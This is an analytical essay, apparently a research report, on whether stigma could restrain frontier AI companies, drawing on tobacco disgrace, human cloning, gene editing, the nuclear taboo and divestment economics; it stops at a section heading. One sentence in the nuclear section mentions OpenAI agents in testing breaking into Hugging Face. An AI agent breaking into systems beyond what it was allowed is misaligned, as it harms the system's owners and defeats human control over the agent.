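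A survey of Russian adults fits Goffman's point about expectations. Three quarters thought that tobacco companies definitely or perhaps bribed politicians, but only a minority called the companies unethical, apparently because respondents considered bribery normal for a corporation.

Nearly all of this research measures whether people smoke and what they think of tobacco companies. But supporting Miller's theory requires evidence that people refused to work for the industry or fund it.

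### What the staff thought

The best evidence comes from Philip Morris's own files. In 1990 its vice chairman, R. W. Murray, predicted "severe morale problems" within a few years. By 1993 outside directors had noticed such problems and found them odd in a company that was still "wildly profitable". Philip Morris had bought the food company Kraft in 1988, and one employee asked whether it really wanted food customers to know that a cigarette company owned the brands they bought.

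McDaniel and Malone (2015), in *What Is Our Story?*, studied about 200 internal documents, including a 1998 survey of employees at the American cigarette business. On a scale from 1 to 5, employees rated morale at 2.3 and whether people could believe senior management at 2.8. But they rated the company at 3.8 for social responsibility and 3.7 for ethics, among its best scores. In the year of the settlement, the staff were unhappy and distrusted their bosses but did not think their company was unethical. They resemble the stigmatized people in Goffman's book who think that others fall short. The survey covered only people who had stayed, so it missed anyone who had left in shame or had never applied.

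Some employees do seem to have been troubled. When the company began presenting itself as responsible in 1999, it invited staff to suggest ways of reducing youth smoking and received around 200 ideas over three years. It gave awards for three, including a proposal to advertise a school program in an education newspaper. The rejected suggestions included a national smoking age of 21 and, from one employee, closing the factories. Others objected to the company's new approach. After watching a company commercial that admitted light cigarettes were no safer than ordinary ones, a member of an employee focus group asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?"

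Disgrace made senior staff, too, question the purpose of their business, but the business went on as before. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) follows a task force of 23 senior employees and consultants that Philip Morris set up in late 2000 to define corporate responsibility. Its members asked "Why do we exist?" and spent nine months looking for the company's contribution to society. They debated whether smokers' pleasure counted and whether the company should apologize for its past. An early draft of the company's principles promised to create social as well as economic value. The version that employees received in October 2001 promised returns to the parent company and left out social value.

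There is much less evidence about hiring. A Philip Morris plan for 1990 to 1994 warned that a bad image could make it harder to hire and keep good employees, but the warning doesn't show that a shortage occurred. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (2025), an American research center critical of the industry, complained that health groups had paid little attention to Philip Morris's presence at campus job fairs and at 35 major university career centers. Companies can also pay people more to do disreputable work. The internal documents that researchers have published do not show that the industry ever had to leave important posts empty because nobody respectable would take them.

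Shame appears more clearly among people who sold cigarettes but thought of themselves as healers. In *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products*, a pharmacy employee said she had been embarrassed to sell cigarettes to customers with asthma who had just bought an inhaler, and relieved when the store stopped. Selling cigarettes contradicted what she thought a pharmacy was for. Cigarette factory workers face no such contradiction, so they may feel less shame.

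### Universities, shareholders and profits

Scientists have been more willing than job applicants to shun tobacco companies. In 2013 the medical journal *BMJ* announced that it would stop publishing research funded by the industry. After Philip Morris International promised nearly $1 billion in 2017 to a foundation for ending smoking, the deans of 17 North American schools of public health said they would refuse the foundation's money.

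Earlier, the companies had used research grants to keep allies. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004), Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone found that Philip Morris made similar arguments to Johns Hopkins and Yale against selling their tobacco shares, stressing its financial contributions to the universities. Johns Hopkins sold its shares anyway. Malone pointed out the contradiction in selling the stock while still accepting money from tobacco profits.

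In 1990, advocates of divestment began pressing American pension funds and other public investors to sell their tobacco shares. According to *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco* (Wander and Malone, 2007), the advocates asked whether the investments were ethical, whether a state should profit from an illness it also pays to treat, and whether an industry facing so many lawsuits was a safe place for savings. Philip Morris replied that pension funds must serve only their own members. Only seven states sold their tobacco shares, though campaigners got divestment debated in at least 18 others. The companies seem to have feared the publicity as well as the sales. Tobacco in Australia's *The tobacco industry in Australian society* reports that internal documents show concern that divestment would deepen the industry's stigma.

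The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), one of the largest American pension funds, decided in 2000 to sell its tobacco shares. In 2016, with tobacco stocks at an all-time high, its investment committee narrowly voted to reconsider, as UCSF (2016) recounts. Its consultant estimated that staying out of tobacco had cost the fund about $3 billion. The fund had also not divested completely. R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers* quotes California's treasurer, John Chiang, saying that its outside managers still had $547 million in tobacco. In December 2016 the board kept the ban and extended it to those managers. Campaigners have since won over many private institutions, and Tobacco Free Portfolios (2022), which leads this work, counts tobacco-free policies at financial institutions in 22 countries.

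None of this stopped the companies from making money. Cigarettes are so addictive, a 2016 submission to CalPERS explained, that the companies could raise prices and keep their profits while people smoked less. The submission also warned that this could not continue indefinitely, since remaining smokers were smoking less and trying harder to quit. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, earned about $8.1 billion in 2023 on revenue of about $24.5 billion, even though its American cigarette shipments fell by nearly 10 percent that year. Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek (2024), in *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*, found that the volume of cigarettes sold by nine leading companies declined steadily from 2008 to 2023, and that newer products still brought in little.

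### The time Philip Morris nearly left

Disgrace came closest to driving a company out of tobacco in the early 1990s. Murray wrote in 1990 that Philip Morris should try to improve its situation for two years and, if that failed, get rid of tobacco. In 1994 senior managers proposed to the board that the company separate its food and cigarette businesses. They cited bad publicity, lawsuits and a boycott of Kraft products. The share price rose on the news. A month later the managers withdrew the plan on the advice of the company's lawyers, and the chief executive who had supported it soon resigned.

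Money mattered at least as much as shame in that episode. Investors valued Philip Morris like a tobacco company, so any food company it bought lost value on the day of the purchase. Analysts told the company's managers that investor clients paid about 40 percent less for its shares because of the "litigation time bomb". Those clients feared court judgments, which is different from being embarrassed to own the stock, although the same revelations contributed to both.

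Selling the cigarette business would also have changed little at first, because a competitor would have bought Marlboro. The replacement problem applies to whole companies too. The sale might still have weakened the industry politically by removing its richest lobbyist.

Philip Morris chose to repair its image instead. Its own research in 2000 found it among the least trusted corporations in the country, according to *‘Public enemy no. 1’*, an account of the industry's donations to AIDS groups. It advertised its charity work and renamed the parent company Altria. By 2004, Altria had climbed from last place to 48th in a ranking of 60 prominent companies by reputation, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. It did later split off Kraft in 2007 and its foreign cigarette business in 2008, but it kept Marlboro in the United States. It also supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration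 authority over tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law, complaining that it would protect the market leader.

### How much of this was stigma?

Fortune (2026) attributed the latest smoking rate to a combination of taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education and changing attitudes. Nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these factors, and there are reasons to doubt that anyone could.

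The settlement alone changed several things at once. Right afterward, the companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, or roughly a fifth. Economists usually estimate that a 10 percent price increase cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4 percent, so this one would have cut it by about 8 percent even if nobody's opinion of the industry had changed. In the same years, the settlement also funded Truth and removed cigarette advertising from billboards. Researchers cannot separate these effects by timing alone. Reviewers of the campaign studies had the same problem with California's program, which pioneered the method. They left it out because published evaluations had assessed its attacks on the industry together with everything else it did.

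Some researchers don't treat stigma as a separate cause. *E‐cigarettes, vaping and performativity in the context of tobacco denormalisation* includes taxes, smoking bans and plain packaging within denormalization, while *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* describes models in which laws change people's beliefs about smoking, and those beliefs change what they do. For example, a ban on smoking in restaurants makes smoking inconvenient and makes it look odd, and people who think it odd are more likely to support the next ban. If that is right, it makes little sense to divide the decline between stigma and law, because each produced some of the other.

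More than half of the fall in smoking since 1965 came before 1990, when large campaigns against the industry began, so health warnings and other early changes could reduce smoking without such campaigns. Advertising against the industry probably added to the decline among teenagers. Some of the recent decline is a shift from cigarettes to electronic cigarettes. From 2017 to 2023, the number of adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by 6.8 million while the number who used only electronic ones rose by 7.2 million, according to CDC figures in ASHE's *CDC: Adult smoking hits 60-year low*.

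### How far tobacco resembles AI

Cigarettes kill nearly 500,000 Americans a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers, and most families knew someone who had died from smoking. The catastrophe that Miller fears from superintelligence has not happened, and it might leave no one alive to campaign against the industry. An AI stigma would therefore have to rest on forecasts, or on smaller harms such as lost jobs and hacking, which a company can promise to fix.

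Campaigners could also expose the tobacco industry's lies. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, have said publicly that their work might lead to human extinction, so leaked proof that they believed this would surprise few people. Leaks might still hurt a company if they showed it had hidden a particular danger or broken a promise.

More than four in ten adults smoked when the campaign against cigarettes began, but most smokers say they want to quit, and few would defend the product to their children. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI chatbots, many of them for work or study, and most don't want to stop, so an advocate who attacks the companies may seem to be attacking something useful. But nobody uses superintelligence yet. New cigarettes were the same as old ones, whereas new AI models could be far more powerful than today's, so a person can like current chatbots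 and still want companies not to build those models.

The difference in timescale is harder to overcome. The settlement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report, and the smoking rate took another 26 years to fall below 10 percent. Some effects came sooner. Philip Morris's managers were ready to split the company only four years after California's first anti-smoking commercial, but by then the industry had been under attack for three decades. If AI companies are within a few years of building something dangerous, a campaign that worked as slowly as the one against tobacco would succeed much too late.

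In one respect, the tobacco case may understate how well stigma would work against AI. Tobacco companies could put up with the contempt of scientists and pension funds because they sell an old, addictive product that needs little new science and pays for itself. A frontier AI company depends on many more outsiders, as Miller argued in reply to a reader who brought up pornography.

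## Do human cloning and the nuclear taboo show that a technology can be shunned?

Human cloning, one of Miller's precedents, is in some ways a closer match for superintelligence than cigarettes are. Superintelligence does not exist yet, while cigarettes had been on sale for generations before anyone tried to disgrace the companies that made them. Scientists have known how to clone a mammal from an adult since the 1990s, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Nuclear weapons are a different case, since nine countries have them but none has used one in war since 1945. Many scholars attribute this to a taboo, a prohibition so widely accepted that leaders hardly consider breaking it.

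### From Dolly to the cloned monkeys

To clone an animal, researchers take an egg cell and replace its nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy. They then implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. A team at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh did this with a cell from a sheep's udder and announced the lamb, Dolly, in February 1997. She was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts.

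Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes Richard Seed, who said in 1998 that he would clone people: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." Seed never did, and so far neither has anyone else. People at AI companies now defend their work in much the same way as Seed did.

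European countries began signing an agreement against cloning people in January 1998. Japan made it a crime in 2000 and Britain in 2001, and dozens of other countries passed similar laws. The U.S. House of Representatives twice voted for a ban, but the Senate never agreed, so no federal statute forbids cloning a person. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that anyone who wants to try needs its permission, and some states have their own bans.

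This agreement did not produce a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to ban the cloning of babies. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the ban to cover cloning embryos for research too. After years of deadlock, the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, in March 2005 to adopt a nonbinding declaration against all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. Britain and China opposed cloning babies but voted no because they wanted to keep that research legal. Opponents of superintelligence could lose a treaty in the same way if some of them insist that it also cover ordinary AI.

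In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a sect that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let anyone test her. A team in Oregon reported in 2013 that it had cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, without implanting any. In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, the first primates produced by Dolly's method, and in 2024 Chinese scientists described a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived for more than two years. Companies also clone pets, charging around $50,000 for a dog.

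### Why has nobody cloned a person?

The obvious explanation is moral revulsion. In Gallup polls since 2001, large majorities of Americans have consistently called human cloning morally wrong. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's disgust at cloning was a kind of wisdom they could not fully explain. A doctor who cloned a child would probably lose the respect of nearly every colleague.

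But the monkey experiments suggest that a low success rate has also held back human cloning. The Shanghai team produced the two healthy macaques from the cells of a fetus, after implanting embryos in 21 surrogates. It also tried cells from adults, which anyone who wanted to copy a living adult would have to use. Of the 42 surrogates who received those embryos, 22 became pregnant and only two gave birth to live babies, which soon died. A clinic with that record would struggle to find surrogates even among people who had no moral objection.

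Demand for human cloning is weak too. Most people who cannot conceive have other options, and a clone of a dead child would be a different child with the same genes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts only cases where an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. It is hard to say who would have gained much from cloning people, so cloning may not qualify.

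As for law, the bans surely deterred some doctors, but nobody seems to have produced a clone in the countries without them either.

In vitro fertilization (IVF) gives some idea of what would have happened if more people had wanted clones. Before 1978, many theologians and doctors condemned the plan to conceive babies in a laboratory dish, and Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the two men developing it. Then Louise Brown was born healthy, and infertile couples asked for the same treatment. More than ten million IVF children have been born since. Revulsion probably helped to stop human cloning, but the procedure was also dangerous and had few potential customers. Frontier AI has far more customers, most of whom have come to no obvious harm.

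### The scientist who went ahead

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and the edit was meant to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors already had a safe way to keep a father from passing on the virus, so the editing risked unintended changes to the girls' DNA for very little benefit.

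More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, as did many more abroad. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practicing medicine illegally. China then changed its criminal law to cover anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo. In this case disgrace came before a specific law, as Miller expects.

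The stigma worked less well before the announcement. Several American scientists knew what He was doing, and some told him they disapproved, but none made his work public. The news came out when a journalist found documents about the trial. Miller expects a hostile public to report people who break a ban, but exposing a colleague may have felt worse to these scientists than disapproving in private.

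Investors have since become interested. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American company researching embryo editing, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange. Another startup, Manhattan Genomics, had similar plans. Only six months earlier, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on editing embryos to make babies. Preventive said it would first find out whether the method could be safe. The $30 million is tiny compared with what investors put into AI, and Congress has for years stopped the FDA from considering trials of this kind of editing. Still, seven years after the scandal, rich and prominent people were willing to be publicly linked to the goal.

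He Jiankui's punishment may even have made this easier. Critics attacked his secrecy, his haste and his misleading consent forms, so a company that promises to be open and patient can present itself as his opposite. In Hudson's terms, much of the disgrace was event stigma, attached to his conduct, and less of it was core stigma, attached to embryo editing itself. An AI company can likewise contrast itself with a rival after the rival has an accident.

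### Other technologies that people held back

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because machines that nobody built leave little trace. His examples include radiological "death dust", weather warfare and a proposed bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has put his longer list at about 160 candidates, many of which still need investigation. He accepts that governments and companies dropped projects for many reasons, including cost and infighting, and that only a few cases seem to reflect treaties, public pressure or real concern about risk. He also names conditions that made restraint easier, such as long development with no profitable product along the way and a single institution in charge, and finds them missing or weaker for AI.

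AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three closer studies. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but showing that would require the experiments they oppose. Opposition to experiments has probably kept human cloning dangerous in a similar way.

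The geoengineering case also suggests that a taboo on research can be fragile. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. In a small field, a few respected people can end a prohibition as well as uphold it. AI research is no longer a small field, and thousands of people have built careers in it.

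Public opposition slowed nuclear power mostly through regulation. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build, and because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply. Italy banned nuclear power, while France built many plants. In medicine, ethics boards rarely allow challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month. People blame an ethics board if a volunteer dies, but not for the deaths an earlier vaccine would have prevented, so the board has a strong incentive to refuse.

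AI Impacts thinks the main reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation in these cases is that most of the benefit in all of them would have gone to the public. Pfizer would not have earned the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. But an AI company can charge for much of the value its models create.

### Tannenwald's case for a nuclear taboo

Many people in 1945 expected armies to use nuclear weapons again. In *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*, the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2018) treats their non-use since then as the most important feature of the nuclear age. She had already set out her explanation for it in a 1999 article and a 2007 book. The usual explanation is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they fear a nuclear attack in return, but she objected that this cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear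 weapons against enemies that had none. It was the only nuclear power until 1949, and it later fought North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq without using its arsenal.

Part of her evidence comes from what officials said to each other. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Because they saw the taboo as an obstacle, their remarks are better evidence that it existed than those of people who approved of it. In 1968 General William Westmoreland set up a small group in Vietnam to study the use of nuclear weapons near the besieged base of Khe Sanh. Officials in Washington were so afraid the press would find out that they told him to stop.

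Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo arose partly from political pressure, not only from the horror of Hiroshima. Most Americans approved of that bombing, and Eisenhower's government tried to treat nuclear weapons as ordinary ones. Over the following years, a mass movement against nuclear tests, countries without the bomb, and diplomats at the United Nations made that position harder to hold. If she is right, campaigners helped to create a stigma that a superpower did not want, which is probably the most encouraging precedent for Miller's supporters.

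The same records also allow explanations that rely less on morality. North Korea and North Vietnam had allies with nuclear weapons, so deterrence may have played some part. Before the 1991 war with Iraq, General Colin Powell had his staff work out what a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops would involve. They found that seriously damaging one division would take a considerable number of weapons, which confirmed his view that the weapons were impractical. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep up because they care about their country's reputation and do not want to set a precedent. Choosing between these views is difficult because when officials already have a practical reason not to use nuclear weapons, their restraint does not show whether moral scruples alone would have stopped them.

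### What Americans told the pollsters

Survey experiments can test the nuclear taboo by describing a hypothetical war in which nuclear weapons would be useful. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy it, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional attack was half as likely to work as the nuclear one, about half preferred the nuclear strike. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mostly to fear setting a precedent that might lead other countries to attack America or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion was weak and depended on military usefulness.

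Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, made the choice much harsher. In a war that Iran had started, their respondents chose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent preferred the strike, the two researchers later reported in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* When other respondents were offered a conventional bombing that would kill the same number of civilians, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. Making the strike nuclear seems to have reduced support by about 11 points. This estimate is rough because YouGov questioned only 620 people, according to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, and the researchers divided them among different versions of the story.

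In another version, the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that under half preferred this to invading, but just over 59 percent would support either nuclear strike if the president ordered it. Stanford News (2017) noted that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve. Yet people evidently find it easier to regret a past attack than to rule out a future one when their own soldiers are at risk, because Americans' support for President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs fell from 85 percent in 1945 to 45 percent in 2015.

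Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran a central question with variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. According to UMass Amherst, people asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve of the strike. That may mean that people have scruples that the original questions didn't bring out, or only that a pollster can push the answer either way. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that these surveys use fictitious stories with no real political stakes.

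Later experiments have mostly supported the gloomier view. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 Americans with variants of the Iran story in which the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American troops. Support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save. There was significant support for killing 2 million civilians even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die, although support fell when the story did not mention military deaths. Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible for it.

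These surveys are about the public, whereas Tannenwald's evidence is mainly about leaders. A president and his generals decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they could feel bound by a rule that most voters would drop. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, argues more broadly that the surveys rest on flawed theory and so explain too little about why nobody has used the weapons since 1945. If the taboo is held mainly by officials, campaigners need the support of decision-makers more than they need a majority in the polls.

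Campaigners may also need a different argument. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* summarizes recent work in which Sagan and Valentino showed people competing messages about nuclear use. Warnings that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons reduced support for a strike, even after people had heard opposing arguments. Legal and moral messages had much smaller effects. If opinion about AI works similarly, which nobody has shown, Miller's supporters might persuade more people by explaining what could happen to their families than by calling the researchers evil.

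### The taboo never covered building the bombs

While Dulles's "tabu" grew stronger, the nuclear powers built more and more weapons. The world's arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s at around 70,000 warheads. Governments found the physicists, engineers and machinists they needed to make them.

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. He had campaigned for a nuclear freeze before he arrived in the late 1980s, and he described what he learned in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). Livermore was a good place to test whether stigma could drive scientists out of a laboratory. Protesters had been blocking its gates for years, and police had arrested more than a thousand of them in a single demonstration. American Catholic bishops had also questioned the morality of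 nuclear deterrence.

Many of the scientists Gusterson studied were liberals and many went to church, unlike the warmongers protesters imagined. They had come for interesting physics, excellent equipment and a secure job that didn't require constantly seeking grants. Nearly all believed they were building weapons so that nobody would use them, since an enemy who feared retaliation would not attack. Some even thought their work more ethical than designing conventional weapons, which armies do use. New employees absorbed this thinking from colleagues, and secrecy made it hard to discuss the work with anyone else.

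The taboo on using nuclear weapons therefore made it easier to justify building them. A physicist could share the protesters' horror of nuclear war and see it as the reason for his job. AI researchers who join a company to make AI safer can reason similarly. The more frightening people find AI, the more important such a job may seem.

Congress disrupted nuclear weapons designers' work more than shame did when it suspended nuclear tests in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Public protest had helped put a test ban on the agenda, but the suspension applied to scientists who had never felt ashamed of their work. The laboratories moved to computer simulation and kept hiring. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that Los Alamos, a weapons design laboratory, had hired about 3,300 people in two years as it prepared to make plutonium cores again, bringing its staff to more than 17,000.

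Some campaigners have tried to extend the stigma from using nuclear weapons to owning them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in a treaty that bans developing and possessing nuclear weapons as well as using them. Many countries have joined the treaty, but no nuclear-armed country has.

### Building and using AI

A government can benefit from a nuclear weapon without exploding it, because the weapon deters enemies, but an AI company gets almost nothing from a model it never runs. It needs revenue from customers to train the next model, and its staff use a new model to write code and do research before anyone outside has access. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a taboo on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented the attack. To be of much use, a taboo on frontier AI would have to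 cover training, and the history of the weapons laboratories suggests that training would be harder to stigmatize than release.

It would also be harder to tell who had broken a taboo on frontier AI. The whole world would know about a nuclear attack within hours. AI Impacts points out that people soon notice when someone starts to build a nuclear power plant, but a data center training a powerful AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial success may also matter less for AI than for nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power can reasonably think that two plants are about twice as bad as one, and count every canceled plant as progress. But if a single AI model could endanger everyone, a norm that restrained nine companies out of ten might achieve very little.

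Miller's supporters have one advantage over people who want to abolish nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Clinton acted against human cloning before any clinic had a business to protect, and nobody sells superintelligence yet. But a cloning clinic would have had to start from nothing, while AI companies can approach superintelligence by improving products that already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

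## Does divestment starve an industry of money?

Governments paid for nuclear weapons, and human cloning never had many investors, so neither case shows whether disgrace can cut an industry off from private money. Campaigners have tried to do that through divestment, which means selling or refusing to hold a company's shares or debt on moral or political grounds. Their best-known targets have been tobacco companies, companies that did business in apartheid South Africa, and producers of coal, oil and gas. Most economic research on divestment suggests that selling shares does little to a company's finances, but refusing to lend can do more, at least to coal companies.

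### From a sold share to a rejected project

When a university sells its shares in an oil company, the sale takes no money from the company. The company was paid when it first issued the shares, and the university is selling them to another investor. The sale can harm the company financially only by lowering its share price.

Suppose investors expect a share to earn $10 a year indefinitely. If the share costs $100, they expect a return of 10 percent. If so many owners sell that the price falls to $90, a new buyer can expect about 11.1 percent. That return is the company's cost of capital, the return investors require to fund it. To raise $900 million, the company would now have to issue 10 million new shares instead of 9 million, which would give the new shareholders a larger part of its future profits. Its managers should then reject a project that would earn 10.5 percent, which they would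 have approved before. A company that has to reject many such projects will grow more slowly.

But a lower price also attracts buyers. The company still earns as much as before, so investors without moral objections can get the same $10 for less money, and they will keep buying until the price has almost recovered. It stays slightly low because these buyers want some compensation for holding more of one industry than they would if they only wanted to spread their risks. They need very little if the industry's shares rise and fall with the rest of the market. Jules van Binsbergen, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors will hold more "dirty" stocks "for almost no inducement".

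Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, turned this reasoning into a formula. It estimates how much shunning adds to the cost of capital of dirty companies, compared with clean ones:

extra cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over a safe asset such as government bonds. V is the dirty companies' share of the stock market's value, and γ is the proportion of wealth held by investors who refuse to own those companies. The fraction γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of those investors' wealth to the wealth of the investors who remain to take up the shares. ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. If they always moved together, ρ would be 1, the last term would be zero, and shunning would have no effect.

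Berk and van Binsbergen set the risk premium at 6 percent. They counted a company as clean if it belonged to FTSE4Good, an index of companies that meet certain social and environmental standards, and as dirty if it was only in the same provider's ordinary American index. By this definition, dirty companies made up 27 percent of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of clean companies. Funds with social or environmental aims held about 2 percent of mutual fund money. With these numbers, the formula raises the return investors require from dirty companies by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A dirty company that raised $10 billion would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year for its investors, too little for its board to notice.

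The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to larger numbers of divesting investors.

| Assumptions | Extra cost of capital, in basis points |
|---|---|
| 2% of wealth refuses | 0.44 |
| 2% refuses, and dirty companies are 18% of the market with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.79 |
| 33% refuses, the highest estimate from industry groups | 10.6 |
| 50% refuses | about 22 |
| 80% refuses | about 88 |

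Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divesting investors would need to make up more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. The high correlation between dirty and clean shares is only part of the reason. Even if the two were uncorrelated, a refusal by 2 percent of investors to hold dirty shares would raise those companies' cost of capital by only about 3.3 basis points.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) had found a less discouraging threshold in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*. In their model, too, polluting companies' share prices fall because fewer investors share the risk. But a polluter can pay to clean up its production and win the green investors back. They calculated that green investors would need to hold more than 20 percent of the money before any polluter found this worthwhile, and that such investors held at most 10 percent at the time.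 Their threshold is lower than 80 percent partly because they asked when the first company would reform, which can happen well before the whole industry has trouble raising money.

Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against share prices from 2002 to 2021. When a company joined FTSE4Good, its share price rose by about 0.24 percent, an effect indistinguishable from chance, and the implied change in its cost of capital was even smaller. This is a fairly mild test, since leaving an ethical index is much less severe than public disgrace. The formula also assumes that everyone who doesn't divest cares only about risk and return and can easily buy more shares. Those assumptions fit large listed companies better than a company that depends on a few banks.

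### Do disreputable shares earn more?

If shunning a company makes its capital more expensive, investors willing to own it should earn unusually high returns. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk tested this in *The Price of Sin* (2009), using American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. They found that pension funds and other institutions sensitive to social norms held less of these "sin stocks" than of comparable stocks. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable stocks, several hundred times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate.

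Hong and Kacperczyk thought that neglect by investors explained some of this extra return, but they also mentioned the risk of lawsuits, which was severe for tobacco companies. In *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017), David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi found that the extra return disappeared once they allowed for two traits common among sin companies, high profitability and cautious investment. Companies with these traits have tended to earn high returns whether or not anyone disapproves of them.

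Their result weakens the case for a stigma effect but doesn't quite rule one out. A company that had to pay more for capital would probably invest cautiously and choose only very profitable projects, so shunning could have helped produce the traits that seem to explain the returns. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of shunning from the effect of those traits.

### South Africa and the banks

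Starting in the 1970s, opponents of apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white rule, pressed American churches, universities and cities to sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. By the end of the 1980s, about 150 educational institutions had divested, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In 1986 Congress overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto and banned new American investment in the country.

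Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, looked for this pressure in the share prices of banks and corporations with South African operations when legislators or shareholders announced new measures, and when companies announced that they were leaving. They also studied South Africa's own financial markets. They found little discernible effect anywhere, and suggested that the boycott had mainly moved shares and operations to investors and countries that cared less.

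The result is weaker evidence about campaigns against a company's main business. Most of the American companies did so little business in South Africa that losing all of it would hardly have changed what they were worth. An oil company that had to stop selling oil would lose far more of its value.

South Africa's lenders had a more visible effect. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand fell steeply, and within weeks the government had suspended repayment of much of the country's foreign debt. Campaigners had been pressing the banks for years, but South Africa was also in a state of emergency, and Chase's chairman later said the bank had acted to protect its assets. It is hard to tell how much moral pressure added to the banks' fear of losing money.

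The episode shows how a loan differs from a share. A shareholder can exit only by finding a buyer, but a lender can wait for repayment and refuse to lend again, which leaves the borrower with less money. The borrower then has to find another bank that knows it well enough to trust it.

### When banks stopped lending to coal

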